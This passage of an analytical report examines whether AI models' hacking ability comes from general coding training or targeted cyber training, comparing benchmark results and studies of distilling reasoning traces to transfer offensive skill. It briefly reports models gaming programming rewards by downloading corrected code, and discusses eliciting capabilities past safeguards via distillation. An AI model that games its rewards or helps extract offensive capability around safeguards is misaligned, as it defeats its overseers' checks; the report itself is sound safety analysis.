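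Some of Opus 5's hacking skill may have come from sources other than its coding skill. Its knowledge runs to May 2026, so its training data may include a good deal of recent security writing, such as Anthropic's detailed account of what Mythos Preview did. The training data also included synthetic data from other models that Anthropic does not name. If some of those models were good at hacking, Opus 5 might have picked up part of the skill from them, even from text unrelated to hacking.

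Opus 5 also shows a split between finding flaws and exploiting them. Anthropic compared it with Claude Mythos 5, the June successor to Mythos Preview, on programs from a public bug-hunting collection. Quartz reports that Opus 5 found vulnerabilities 79.4% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. But Opus 5 produced working exploits in 4 challenges, while Mythos 5 did so in 13. Those counts are small, but Anthropic ran five cyber evaluations in total and concluded that Opus 5 was substantially behind at exploitation.

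The thought experiment predicts this pattern, although the cause must be somewhat different. Opus 5 has read the public web, so it has presumably seen the standard methods of attack. If its weakness comes from its training, it more likely lacks practice than knowledge, much as someone can read many books about chess and still play badly.

According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic says it deliberately caused the gap by not training Opus 5 directly on offensive tasks. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the claim that hacking skill is purely a by-product of coding skill. If leaving out offensive training makes a model worse at exploitation, including it should make a model better, so Mythos 5's skill may come partly from such training. Anthropic's statements don't contradict one another, because it could have trained Mythos 5 for cyber tasks but not Mythos Preview. But Mythos 5 is only modestly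 better than Mythos Preview at exploit development, so any such training added little to the earlier model's ability.

The gap might instead come from a small difference in general ability. In the 20-step example, a model that completes 90% of steps succeeds about a third as often as one that completes 95%, which is close to the observed ratio of 4 to 13. However, Anthropic reports that Opus 5 is comparable to Mythos 5 on many general evaluations and ahead on some, which is evidence against this explanation. Targeted training probably contributed to the gap, but the comparison does not prove it, because it was not a controlled experiment and the two models may differ in size and in many details of training.

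### OpenAI's models and their cyber variants

The premise that models are not trained specifically in security skills is false for at least one OpenAI model. SecurityBrief Asia reports that OpenAI said it had trained GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released in February 2026, to identify software vulnerabilities. Fortune (2026) attributed the security concerns about the model to the same capabilities that made it good at writing, testing and reasoning about code. Both accounts can be true, because a model may get some of its hacking skill from general training and some from training in finding flaws.

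The published scores give little idea of how much that training added. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model does no better than its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on professional-level capture-the-flag puzzles. On CVE-Bench, a test of breaking into web applications, it scores 90%, against 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI ran 34 of these challenges three times each, so the difference is about three attempts out of 102. GPT-5.2-Codex may have had similar training, and its CVE-Bench score already left little room for improvement.

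OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first "High" capability model in cybersecurity even though it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. The model passed the company's warning thresholds on all three of its cyber evaluations, and OpenAI decided it could not rule the level out. A new rating can therefore reflect a small improvement that crosses a threshold, so it isn't evidence of a sudden gain in skill.

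OpenAI also offers special versions of its models to security professionals. If these versions have extra hacking skill, OpenAI must have added it by some means beyond general training. If they merely refuse less, the ordinary model already had the skill. OpenAI's descriptions support both possibilities. When it released GPT-5.2-Codex, it announced a pilot of "more permissive models" for vetted defenders, which suggests fewer refusals. By June 2026 it was calling an improved GPT-5.5-Cyber its "strongest model yet" for finding and helping to patch vulnerabilities, as quoted in The Hacker News' *OpenAI Expands Daybreak With GPT-5.5-Cyber to Help Defenders Patch Security Flaws* (2026). It also said the model could sustain deeper analysis of large programs.

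That may well be added skill, but a model that no longer refuses partway through an investigation would also seem to sustain deeper analysis. A fair test would compare the cyber variant with a version of the ordinary model that has no safeguards, using the same tools and the same token budget. Developers make such versions, and Anthropic uses what it calls "helpful-only" models in some of its own evaluations. If the cyber variant still did better, that would show OpenAI had added skill. Without this comparison, GPT-5.5-Cyber is moderate evidence of targeted skill, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, whose most visible change was a drop in refusals, is weaker evidence.

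The AI Security Institute was therefore right to say "if". GPT-5.5's developer had said it trained an earlier model to find vulnerabilities, so GPT-5.5's strong results may not come from general progress alone.

### Do hacking scores follow general ability?

If hacking skill is a by-product of general ability, the two should rise together across models, and broadly they do. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* compares its estimate for cyber tasks with results from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of software tasks AI models can complete. Before Mythos Preview, the length of tasks that models could complete doubled every 4.7 months for cyber and every 4.2 months for software. Leaving out any one model moves the cyber figure to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the two rates are too close to tell apart.

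Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the cyber trend predicted. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploit development, into a single score and fitted a straight line to the progress since early 2025. Mythos Preview reached its score about seven months earlier than the trend predicted (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 about three months earlier (1 to 5 months).

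General ability seems to have jumped at about the same time. Anthropic combined hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, into an index of overall capability, and found that its models had recently improved 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before. The range is wide because the estimate depends on where the earlier period ends, and few benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely. Anthropic attributes the acceleration to specific advances by its human researchers but keeps the details secret. Cyber and general scores both accelerated, as the by-product claim predicts, but the measurements are too rough to show whether they accelerated by the same amount.

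Epoch AI found a clear leap in exploitation but was unsure about discovery. Twenty-one notable organisations recorded 142% more serious vulnerabilities in April 2026 than their 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May, which looks like the effect of a much better model. But Anthropic had also offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on them. When Mythos Preview examined curl, a data transfer program that had been heavily checked and already scanned by other AI tools, it found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. A general improvement in reading code should have helped with discovery too, so a leap mainly in exploitation needs further explanation. Gains in reliability, which multiply over many steps, could explain it, and so could targeted practice.

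Another departure occurred within a single model. Epoch AI distinguishes an early version of Mythos Preview, which was very close to GPT-5.5 on cyber tests, from the much stronger one that Anthropic gave its partners in April. In AISI's tests, the early version completed the simulated attack on a company network in three of ten attempts and never completed Cooling Tower, the industrial range. The later version completed the company network attack in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. Much of Mythos Preview's lead therefore appeared late in its training. Developers often do their most specialised training at that stage, but also a lot of general training, and the scores aren't enough to tell which was responsible.

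### Why comparing models can't settle the cause

Even a perfect correlation between general and cyber scores would not show what caused the cyber scores to rise. Suppose a developer releases four models in a row, each with more general training and more security data than the last, and the hacking score rises every time. The general training could account for the whole rise, or the security data could, and the four scores would be the same either way.

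Suppose that a model's hacking score is aG + bS, where G is the amount of general training, S is the amount of security training, and a and b measure how much each kind helps. If the developer always increases the two together, so that S = kG, the score equals (a + bk)G. A researcher who plots hacking scores against general ability can then estimate the sum a + bk, but can't determine a and b separately. Adding more models doesn't help if they all have the same k.

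Other factors complicate real comparisons of general and cyber scores. A company with more money can buy more computing power and hire more security experts. Testers tend to give newer models larger token budgets and better agent software, which raise scores on both kinds of test. General indices usually include programming benchmarks, and cyber benchmarks reward general skills such as using a command line, so the two measures overlap.

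Separating a from b requires models that differ in one kind of training but not the other. Among large commercial models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 come closest to this, if Anthropic's account is accurate, because general ability rose between them and neither model was deliberately trained on cyber tasks. Cyber scores rose too, so a is very probably greater than zero. Opus 5 is worse than Mythos 5 at exploitation, which suggests that b is also greater than zero, but this evidence is weaker because other differences between the two models could explain the gap.

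### Will further progress bring more offensive capability?

Carlini and colleagues saw no reason to think that Mythos Preview marked a plateau, and they have been right so far. Two OpenAI models have since completed Zero Energy, a hardened range that the AI Security Institute (AISI) had expected no model released in 2026 to solve. This success doesn't confirm the by-product claim, because targeted training would also have raised scores. AISI was unsure whether the two models that beat its cyber trend were part of a faster trend or a one-off.

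What a developer can do to limit hacking skill depends on where the skill comes from. If general training supplies nearly all of it, leaving out hacking practice achieves little. If exploitation depends heavily on targeted practice, a company can leave that practice out and sell a model that is good at finding flaws but relatively poor at exploiting them, which is how Anthropic presents Opus 5. The evidence favours a position between the two. Opus 5 is a better attacker than Opus 4.8, although Anthropic says it trained neither model to attack, so leaving out offensive training probably delays the capability without preventing it.

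## What code training gives and what cyber-specific training adds

When a developer adds general and security training at the same time, outsiders cannot tell which made the model a better attacker. Researchers who work with open-weight models can separate the two effects more easily because they choose the extra training data and can test the model before and after. The cleanest design would be an ablation in which two copies of a model get the same code training but only one also gets cyber data. Five projects from 2025 and 2026 come close enough to be useful, but none ran this ablation.

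### Programming models that did badly at hacking

*Cyber-Zero*, an August 2025 paper from Amazon researchers, reported that models with extra programming training solved fewer hacking puzzles than general-purpose models of the same size. It compared two sizes of SWE-agent-LM, an open-weight model that another team had trained to fix problems in software repositories, with Qwen2.5-Instruct on 323 capture-the-flag puzzles. The researchers then trained all four models on the same worked puzzle solutions and tested them again.

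| Model | Parameters | Puzzles solved before cyber training | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct (general) | 7 billion | 10.8% | 16.8% |
| SWE-agent-LM (software repair) | 7 billion | 0% | 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct (general) | 32 billion | 23.2% | 27.9% |
| SWE-agent-LM (software repair) | 32 billion | 12.7% | 26.3% |

The researchers read through the smaller SWE-agent-LM's attempts and found that it failed to follow basic instructions. They attributed this to severe overfitting, meaning that the model had adapted so closely to its training tasks that it handled other tasks badly. They concluded that skills in debugging and completing code do not transfer to cybersecurity.

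That conclusion goes further than the evidence. A model that refuses every request or can't follow the test's instructions scores zero, whatever it knows about hacking. The scores after cyber training suggest the damage was fairly shallow. The two 7-billion-parameter models finished level, and the larger SWE-agent-LM went from 34 puzzles behind its general counterpart to about five behind. If software tuning had destroyed knowledge the models needed, a short course of puzzle solutions probably wouldn't have restored so much of their performance.

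But the same scores are also evidence against transfer. If training on software repair had given SWE-agent-LM useful hacking skill that was hidden by its trouble with instructions, the model should have overtaken the general one once cyber training fixed that trouble, but it didn't.

The comparison has two other weaknesses. SWE-agent-LM was made from Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct, a version already specialised in code, rather than from the general model it lost to. The researchers did not test Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct, which may have been just as bad at these puzzles. The comparison also provides little evidence about advanced hacking, because 31 of the 34 puzzles that separated the two larger models came from the easiest collection, which is meant for high-school students, and both models failed nearly all the harder ones.

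*Feyospace-v1* (Li, W and colleagues, 2026) compares models that share a parent, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which two other developers had trained further for programming. The parent solved 19.7% of NYU CTF Bench, while one descendant (Nex-N2-mini) solved 4.8% and the other (Ornith 1.5) solved 23.4%. Li and colleagues conclude that programming-oriented training does not reliably transfer to these puzzles, and that its effects range from substantial damage to clear improvement.

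The evidence for damage is much stronger than the evidence for improvement. The percentages are consistent with a set of 188 puzzles, of which the parent solved 37, Nex-N2-mini 9 and Ornith 44. Nex-N2-mini's loss of 28 puzzles is far too large to be chance. Ornith's gain of seven could be chance, since it is about 4 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of roughly 8 points either way if we treat the two scores as independent. The two developers may also have used very different data, and Ornith's could have included security tasks.

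Both comparisons therefore show that training a fairly small model on programming can make it worse at hacking puzzles, and neither gives good evidence that such training improves performance.

### What worked examples of hacking add

Cyber-specific training raised puzzle scores much more consistently. In its main experiment, *Cyber-Zero* trained models from Qwen3, a newer general-purpose family, on 9,464 trajectories, which are records of an agent's reasoning, its commands and their results. A teacher model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote all of them. The 32-billion-parameter student went from solving 22.0% of the 323 puzzles to solving 33.4%, and the two smaller students gained 9 to 10 percentage points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a strong commercial model of the time, solved 37.2%.

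With training, the largest student's score rose from 65.9% to 82.4% on the high-school collection, from 4.7% to 13.5% on the university-level puzzles, and from two out of 40 to seven on the professional ones. Its success rate roughly tripled on the two harder collections, but it still failed more than 80% of the puzzles in each.

In their next project, *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025), Zhuo, Wang and colleagues trained the same three sizes of Qwen3 on only 486 trajectories. Their best model solved 31.9% of the puzzles, or about five fewer puzzles than the earlier model, which was trained on nearly 20 times as many examples. One likely reason so few examples worked nearly as well is that the teacher models had solved real, running copies of the puzzles, whereas the earlier trajectories came from a simulation.

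A few hundred examples cannot contain much of what security specialists know. The student probably learned how to go about an attack, such as what to inspect first and when to abandon an idea, and applied this to knowledge it already had from pretraining. If so, cyber-specific training partly brought out an ability that came from general training.

The student may instead have simply learned the format of the test. The *Cyber-Zero* trajectories followed the format of the agent software used for testing, and the researchers did not train a control student on unrelated tasks in the same format. One of the project's results makes this explanation less likely for the 14-billion-parameter model. When the researchers trained it on only a tenth of the puzzles, in the same format, its score on the high-school collection fell slightly, from 60.4% to 58.2%. With all the training puzzles, it scored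 73.6%. Seeing the format was evidently not enough to raise the score, and the variety of puzzles mattered.

Training on security text alone can also raise scores, but on different tests. *MiST* reports average gains of 13.1 points for its 8-billion-parameter model and 8.6 points for its 32-billion-parameter model on tests that mostly measure security knowledge and analysis. These tests do not show whether the student models also became better at breaking into systems.

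OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss, also from August 2025, gave a stronger model deliberate practice at hacking. Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its "High" level for cyber capability. That result mattered for the decision to release gpt-oss, but it is weak evidence of what similar training would do to a model from 2026.

### Practice at triggering real flaws

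Newer projects have mostly moved from puzzles to real software. Their usual test is CyberGym, where the model has to trigger a flaw it has been told about.

*CyberFactory* trained a 397-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5 on trajectories for triggering flaws, writing patches and answering security questions. With an hour for each task, the original model solved 29.6% of CyberGym and the trained model, OpenAegis, solved 58.1%.

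OpenAegis also did much better than its teacher, GLM 5.2, which produced the trajectories and solved 43.3% of CyberGym under the same conditions. OpenAegis started 13.7 points behind GLM 5.2 and gained 28.5, or 208% of the original gap. This is possible because OpenAegis learned only from the teacher's successful attempts. The teacher had also worked from a written guide to analysing vulnerabilities, with which it solved 46.5% in attempts of only 15 minutes. OpenAegis did not have the guide during the test, but it had learned much of the method. It made about one call per task to check its evidence in the way the guide recommends, which the original Qwen model never did.

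Part of the 58.1% depends on the software around the model. When an agent's record of its own work grew too long, the test set-up condensed it into a summary. Cutting off the older material instead lowered the same trained model's score to 45.6%. The other models had the same set-up, but OpenAegis had trained with these summaries and may have benefited more. The researchers had no control model trained on ordinary programming tasks, so they can't show how much of the 28.5 points required security data.

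Li and colleagues used a much larger collection of 164,269 trajectories. About 17% came from ordinary programming tasks and the rest from security and hardware tasks. The group trained three Qwen models on the whole mixture and tested them on all 1,507 CyberGym tasks:

| Starting model | Parameters | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35 billion | 9.8% | 51.3% | 41.5 |
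| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 122 billion | 29.1% | 50.1% | 21.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 54.5% | 63.2% | 8.7 |

The models with the lowest starting scores gained the most. The smallest of the three, which is also the newest by version number, had the highest score before the group trained it. Its original training had already taught it much of what the other two learned from the trajectories, possibly through better general training or through security tasks that Qwen's developers added.

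Training changed how the models worked as well as how often they succeeded. On a 200-task sample, the original Qwen3.6 model submitted more than ten candidate inputs on 20 tasks, apparently using the test's feedback to search for one that worked. After training, it submitted that many on only two tasks. Similarly, in OpenAegis, the share of attempts with five or more submissions fell from 10.4% to 2.0%. In both projects, the trained models seem to have learned to work out a suitable input before submitting anything, which is closer to what a human analyst does than guessing repeatedly.

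A small group made these measurements on its own models. In five of six comparisons, training also made the models more likely to comply with harmful cyber requests, so some of the gain could come from fewer refusals. The group trained no model on just the programming data, which was 17% of the total, so that data's contribution is hard to isolate. Security tasks made up most of the data, and a gain of 41.5 points is hard to explain without them, but the 8.7-point gain is more open to other explanations.

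### Reinforcement learning with a little cyber in the mix

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes training at a much larger scale. Its two main models are Pro, with about a trillion parameters, and Flash, with about 310 billion. During reinforcement learning, 68% of the tasks were programming and only 4% were cybersecurity. In every cyber task, the model had to trigger a known flaw, and an automatic check tested whether the right kind of crash had occurred in the right place.

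The previous generation's Pro model scored 40.0% on CyberGym, while the new Pro and Flash scored 94.0% and 95.1%. These figures aren't comparable with other groups' results, because Xiaomi corrected parts of the benchmark that it considered faulty. On Xiaomi's own cyber test, the Pro model's score rose from 0.0% to 80.2%. The 0.0% probably understates the older model's ability, since that model triggered two in five of the flaws on CyberGym.

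The two generations differ in much more than the 4% of tasks that were cyber, so these gains can't simply be credited to those tasks. Xiaomi reports that on DeepSWE, a test of long software projects, the older Pro model scored 19.0%, while the new one scored 58.4% when its reinforcement learning began and 72.6% by the end. Almost three-quarters of the improvement therefore came from earlier stages. Xiaomi also reports that its cyber scores rose during reinforcement learning, but a large part of the 54-point gain on CyberGym could have come earlier.

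Xiaomi's small model gives a clearer before-and-after comparison. The company trained Qwen3.5-9B on text written by MiMo, about 14% of it on cyber tasks and 30% on programming. The model's score on a smaller version of Xiaomi's cyber test rose from 5.7% to 31.3%. Reinforcement learning on about 1,000 flaw-triggering tasks then raised it to 47.0%. This 15.7-point gain is probably the best available estimate of what cyber practice adds to a model that has already had broad training. But the test tasks closely resembled the training tasks, so the model may have improved less at other kinds of hacking.

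Before this training, Qwen3.5-9B already solved 60.0% of SWE-bench Verified, a public test of fixing real software problems. So a model can be fairly good at repairing programs and still fail almost every task in Xiaomi's test of triggering a specified flaw. Training on MiMo's text raised the repair score by only 1.1 points, while the cyber score rose more than fivefold. Scores on harder programming tests also rose substantially, so programming skill may still have contributed to the cyber gain.

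The Xiaomi report also gives evidence on whether models learn hacking by accident when they cheat on ordinary tasks during reinforcement learning. Xiaomi's models cheated on programming exercises by installing a newer release of the program they were supposed to repair, downloading the corrected source code, or reading online discussions of the solution. None of these shortcuts required breaking into anything. Xiaomi also gave no reward to attempts it confirmed as cheating, which stayed below 2% of the total. Accidental practice therefore probably taught these models little about attacking computers.

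### From a crash to a working exploit

Triggering a flaw is only part of an attack, and the projects had much less success with the rest. Li and colleagues tested their models on ExploitBench, which divides exploit development into five levels. The lower levels include reaching the faulty code and reproducing the flaw. The third requires some control over memory within the particular program under attack, the fourth requires more general control, and the fifth requires running code of the attacker's choice. None of the three models in the main experiment reached the top two levels.

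The group then trained a different model, with 125 billion parameters, on exploit tasks alone. Before this training, the model never got past reproducing a flaw. Afterwards, it reached the third level but no higher on two flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Across the whole benchmark, the share of steps it completed rose from 13.0% to 19.1%.

The training consisted of exploit tasks, so this is direct evidence that practice at exploitation improves it. The improvement was modest, which may partly reflect a shortage of practice material. The group had built 1,601 exploit tasks, compared with almost 70,000 flaw-triggering tasks from public vulnerability records. Li and colleagues mention early runs in which a model of about 300 billion parameters produced complete exploits for several flaws, but they had not yet confirmed these results.

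Model size seems to matter more for exploits than for crashes. The two *MiMo-V2.6* models had the same kind of cyber practice and did equally well on CyberGym, but their results were very different on tests that require an exploit:

| Test | Previous Pro | New Flash | New Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (trigger a described flaw) | 40.0% | 95.1% | 94.0% |
| ExploitBench (progress towards control) | 16.6% | 25.3% | 47.9% |
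| ExploitGym (complete exploit) | 0.2% | 6.0% | 17.8% |

Their programming scores don't explain the difference, since Flash was only four points behind Pro on DeepSWE. Pro has more than three times as many parameters, and Xiaomi spent almost three times as much on its reinforcement learning. A larger model may retain more about attack methods from pretraining, or it may make fewer mistakes over a long series of steps. Flash was not good at exploiting flaws despite its near-perfect skill at triggering them.

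Pro's exploit scores also rose considerably, even though its reinforcement learning tasks went no further than triggering a flaw. Some of the skill therefore probably came from general improvements or from security material in an earlier stage of training. Claude Opus 5 is a stronger example, if Anthropic's statement that it did not train the model specifically for cyber tasks is accurate. In Xiaomi's comparison, Opus 5 scored 70.0% on ExploitBench, compared with 47.9% for Pro and 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A sufficiently capable general model can evidently be better at exploits than a weaker one trained on thousands of real flaws.

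### Why the results seem to disagree

The five projects support cyber-specific training much more strongly than transfer from code, but they also tested it much more directly:

| Project | Starting model | Cyber training | Score before and after | Code-only control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Cyber-Zero* | Qwen3, 32 billion | 9,464 simulated puzzle solutions | 22.0% to 33.4% (puzzles) | Partial: software-repair models with a different parent |
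| CTF-Dojo | Qwen3, 32 billion | 486 verified puzzle solutions | 22.0% to 31.9% (puzzles) | None |
| *CyberFactory* | Qwen 3.5, 397 billion | Triggering flaws, patching, answering questions | 29.6% to 58.1% (CyberGym) | None |
| *Feyospace-v1* | Three Qwen models, 27 to 122 billion | 164,269 trajectories, 83% security and hardware | Gains of 8.7 to 41.5 points (CyberGym) | None |
| *MiMo-V2.6*, small model | Qwen3.5, 9 billion | Mixed text from MiMo, then about 1,000 flaws | 5.7% to 31.3% to 47.0% (Xiaomi's test) | Trained, but no published cyber score |

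The failure of SWE-agent-LM may have as much to do with narrow training as with programming. Tuning a model on one kind of task with one set of tools can leave it unable to work with others. The 7-billion-parameter model lost all of its ability and the 32-billion one about half, as we would expect if larger models have more ability to spare. Xiaomi trained its models with a variety of agent software. In a programming experiment with this method, average success with three agent programs not used in training rose from about 50% to 66%. The experiment didn't test hacking, but it shows that what a model learns can carry over to unfamiliar tools when the training is broad enough. A negative result from narrowly tuned small models is therefore poor evidence about a frontier model trained on many kinds of work.

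The benefit of cyber-specific training also depends on what the model could already do. In *Feyospace-v1*, it raised a weak starting model's score by 41.5 points and a strong one's by 8.7. If this pattern holds for still stronger models, leaving cyber practice out of a frontier model's training would only slightly reduce its ability to trigger flaws, because the model would acquire most of that skill anyway. But three models are too few to establish the pattern, and the strong starting model may have had cyber practice that its developer did not announce.

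The benefit may not shrink in the same way for exploits. The smaller open-weight models gained a lot from practice at triggering flaws but still could not take control of a program. Among Anthropic's much larger models, the one without offensive training matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws but was well behind it at exploiting them. Both results suggest that targeted practice is hardest to replace for exploitation, although size and general reliability clearly matter too.

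The strongest part of the by-product claim is that better programmers are better at discovering flaws. None of the five projects tests this, because neither CyberGym nor the puzzles require a model to notice a flaw nobody has told it to expect.

Xiaomi came close to directly measuring how much programming training improves cyber ability. It trained two copies of the same 9-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, one on programming tasks and the other on cyber tasks, but published scores for each copy only in its own field. Giving the programming copy the cyber test would show whether programming practice had raised its score above the 31.3% from which both copies started, and how far it fell short of the cyber copy's 47.0%. Xiaomi has released the starting model, the tasks and the training software, so another group could run this experiment. The result would separate the effects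 of the two kinds of training, though only for a small model that had already seen cyber examples.

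## What a student model learns from a capable teacher's outputs

In most of these projects, a stronger model wrote the examples that the student learned from. The examples dealt openly with security, so the students' improvement at hacking isn't surprising. Providers of the strongest commercial models refuse many requests for such material, but they sell huge numbers of answers about ordinary programming and defensive security. Researchers have only begun to test whether a student can learn to attack from those answers.

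### How a student learns from text

To a student, a teacher's answer is a series of tokens to predict. The student reads the request and the beginning of the answer, and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Training then adjusts its parameters to make the teacher's actual choice more likely. The quantity that training reduces is called the loss. For one answer, it is

L(θ) = − Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

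Here x is the request, yₜ is the token at position t in the teacher's answer, and θ stands for the student's parameters. The term p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) is the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's token, given the request and all the earlier tokens. The sum Σₜ runs over every position in the answer. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the minus sign turns the sum into a penalty.

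The penalty for a token is about 0.1 if the student gave the teacher's choice a probability of 90%, and about 4.6 if it gave 1%. Training therefore changes the student most where it gave the teacher's choice a low probability. Most tokens in a program are easy to predict, so the few that aren't can account for much of what the student learns.

Under this formula, training only makes the student more likely to write what the teacher wrote in response to the same requests, whatever the text is for. If the student also improves at another task, such as hacking, that is because the two tasks use some of the same parameters.

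In sequence distillation, the student trains on text the teacher has written. A developer who owns the teacher can instead use logit distillation, where the student learns to match the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next token, including those it didn't choose. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) points out that sequence distillation passes on only the surface form of the teacher's outputs. An outsider who buys answers from a closed model usually gets only that surface form. The Frontier Model Forum adds that the student's final ability depends partly on how many outputs the outsider can collect and how much computing power is available for training.

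### What different outputs reveal

Suppose a snack machine's software accepts minus one as a number of items, and the owner asks a capable model why money is missing. The model's final answer is a corrected line of code and a sentence of explanation. A student trained on that answer learns what a good repair looks like, but gets no example of how the teacher found the problem.

A reasoning summary adds an outline, for example that the model identified a possible flaw in the price calculation, tried unusual quantities and got a negative total. The tool interactions are more specific and show which file the model opened, that it tried zero before minus one, and what the program displayed each time. A provider can't easily hide the tool interactions when the model works on the customer's own computer, because that computer has to run the commands.

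The full reasoning trace also contains the reasons for each step and the ideas the teacher model rejected. The teacher might first consider rounding, rule it out because rounding could never lose two euros on one sale, and then try to identify which numbers the customer controls. An attacker would do the same, so a student trained on the trace practises a step used in attacks, and practises it at the right moment, even though the task was an ordinary bug fix.

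A small number of traces can have a large effect. The Decoder's *Getting the right data and telling it to 'wait' turns an LLM* describes how researchers at Stanford University and the Allen Institute for AI trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 problems, with thinking steps written by a Google model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 processors. The student then outperformed o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, on mathematics benchmarks. Training on the whole pool of examples, 59 times larger, brought no further improvement. As with CTF-Dojo's 486 examples of hacking, the student probably learned to make better use of what it already knew. But the comparisons varied only which examples the student saw, and all the examples included thinking steps, so they don't show how much the steps contributed.

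### OpenAI's experiment with reasoning traces

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, includes a more direct test. A teacher from the GPT-6 Astra class carried out programming and defensive-security tasks, and OpenAI then trained two copies of the same student model on records of this work. The records for one copy included the teacher's exact reasoning, while those for the other replaced it with a summary, as an ordinary user would see.

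Both students then had a small amount of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. OpenAI tested them on ExploitBench and on SEC-bench Pro, another test of cyber capability. The Japanese news report 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026) gives these scores:

| Test | Stage | Token budget | Student trained on summaries | Student trained on exact traces | Difference in points |
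|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | About 520,000 | 13.9% | 20.3% | +6.4 |
| ExploitBench | After | About 520,000 | 26.2% | 36.0% | +9.8 |
| ExploitBench | After | About 16,000 | 18.0% | 13.6% | −4.4 |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | About 520,000 | 1.5% | 13.3% | +11.8 |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | About 520,000 | 30.6% | 38.4% | +7.8 |

With the larger budget, the exact traces helped on both tests and at both stages. After reinforcement learning, the trace student scored higher than the summary student by 37% on ExploitBench and 25% on SEC-bench Pro, in relative terms. This is a considerable effect, given that both students started from the same model and learned from the same teacher's work.

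Reinforcement learning had an even larger effect than the traces. It raised the summary student's scores by 12.3 and 29.1 points, while the traces never added more than 11.8. Hiding the traces therefore denies a distiller something useful, but a distiller who can set up practice tasks may recover some of the benefit. The traces still helped after practice on ExploitBench, where the trace student's lead grew from 6.4 to 9.8 points during reinforcement learning.

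The summary student did better than the trace student with a budget of about 16,000 tokens. Raising the budget to about 520,000 tokens increased the summary student's ExploitBench score by 8.2 points and the trace student's by 22.4. The trace student had probably learned its teacher's habit of reasoning at length, which is a handicap when there are too few tokens to finish. According to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), after reinforcement learning the trace student led only at the largest budget that OpenAI tested. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that it led at "higher inference budgets", which suggests an advantage at more than one budget.

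OpenAI's largest budget here, 520,000 tokens, is probably the most relevant to misuse, because a serious attacker would let a model think at length. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack on the Zero Energy range used 73.1 million tokens, about 140 times as many, although the two counts may not be strictly comparable. With more than 520,000 tokens, the trace student's lead might keep growing, or the summary student might catch up.

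The traces may also have helped for reasons other than their content. A full trace is much longer than a summary, so the trace student probably trained on far more text, and the press accounts don't mention whether OpenAI corrected for this. The summary student may also have learned to reason tersely, like a summary, which would hurt its performance on long problems. A third copy trained on only the answers and tool interactions would have shown whether the summaries helped or hurt.

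The same accounts omit margins of error and the numbers of test tasks and training runs, so it's hard to judge whether a lead of 7.8 points could be due to chance. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in keeping its reasoning secret. It plans to repeat the experiment with other students and training methods, which would make the result more convincing.

### Do the visible outputs carry offensive skill?

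Comparing the two students measures what the traces add. It can't show whether training on the visible outputs made the summary student a better attacker, because that requires the student's scores from before the training, which the press accounts also lack.

The published scores limit how much the visible outputs can have added. The summary student scored 1.5% on SEC-bench Pro before reinforcement learning, and no student can score below zero, so the visible outputs added at most 1.5 points. On ExploitBench they added at most 13.9 points, and less if the student could already make some progress. The traces made a difference of 11.8 points on SEC-bench Pro at the same stage, so they evidently carried something useful for that test that the visible outputs largely lacked.

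The summary student's jump to 30.6% after reinforcement learning has at least two possible explanations. The original student might have reached about 30% through the same reinforcement learning alone, in which case the visible outputs contributed nothing. Or the visible outputs might have taught it working habits that rarely led to success on their own, but did so often enough for reinforcement learning to strengthen them. To decide between these explanations, OpenAI would have to give the original student the same reinforcement learning without distillation.

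The published scores are compatible with either explanation, but the share of the gap recovered depends heavily on which is right. If the teacher scored 80% on ExploitBench and the original student reached 25% with reinforcement learning alone, the visible outputs would have recovered 2% of the gap between them, and the outputs with exact traces 20%. If reinforcement learning alone brought the student only to 5%, the shares would be 28% and 41%.

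Even with those figures, the experiment wouldn't show whether a student trained only on answers about ordinary software would learn anything useful for an attack, because the training material also included defensive security work. Defenders often reproduce a flaw to check that it is real, which is also the first step in exploiting it. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI concluded that large quantities of full reasoning, even from authorised work, can give a student skills beyond the original tasks. The results support this for a student with a large token budget.

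### Evidence from chemistry

In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, a study of chemical weapons, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) trained open-weight models on harmless chemistry answers from commercial models whose safeguards were working normally. They compared the students' performance on dangerous chemistry tasks before and after training, a comparison missing from the published accounts of OpenAI's experiment.

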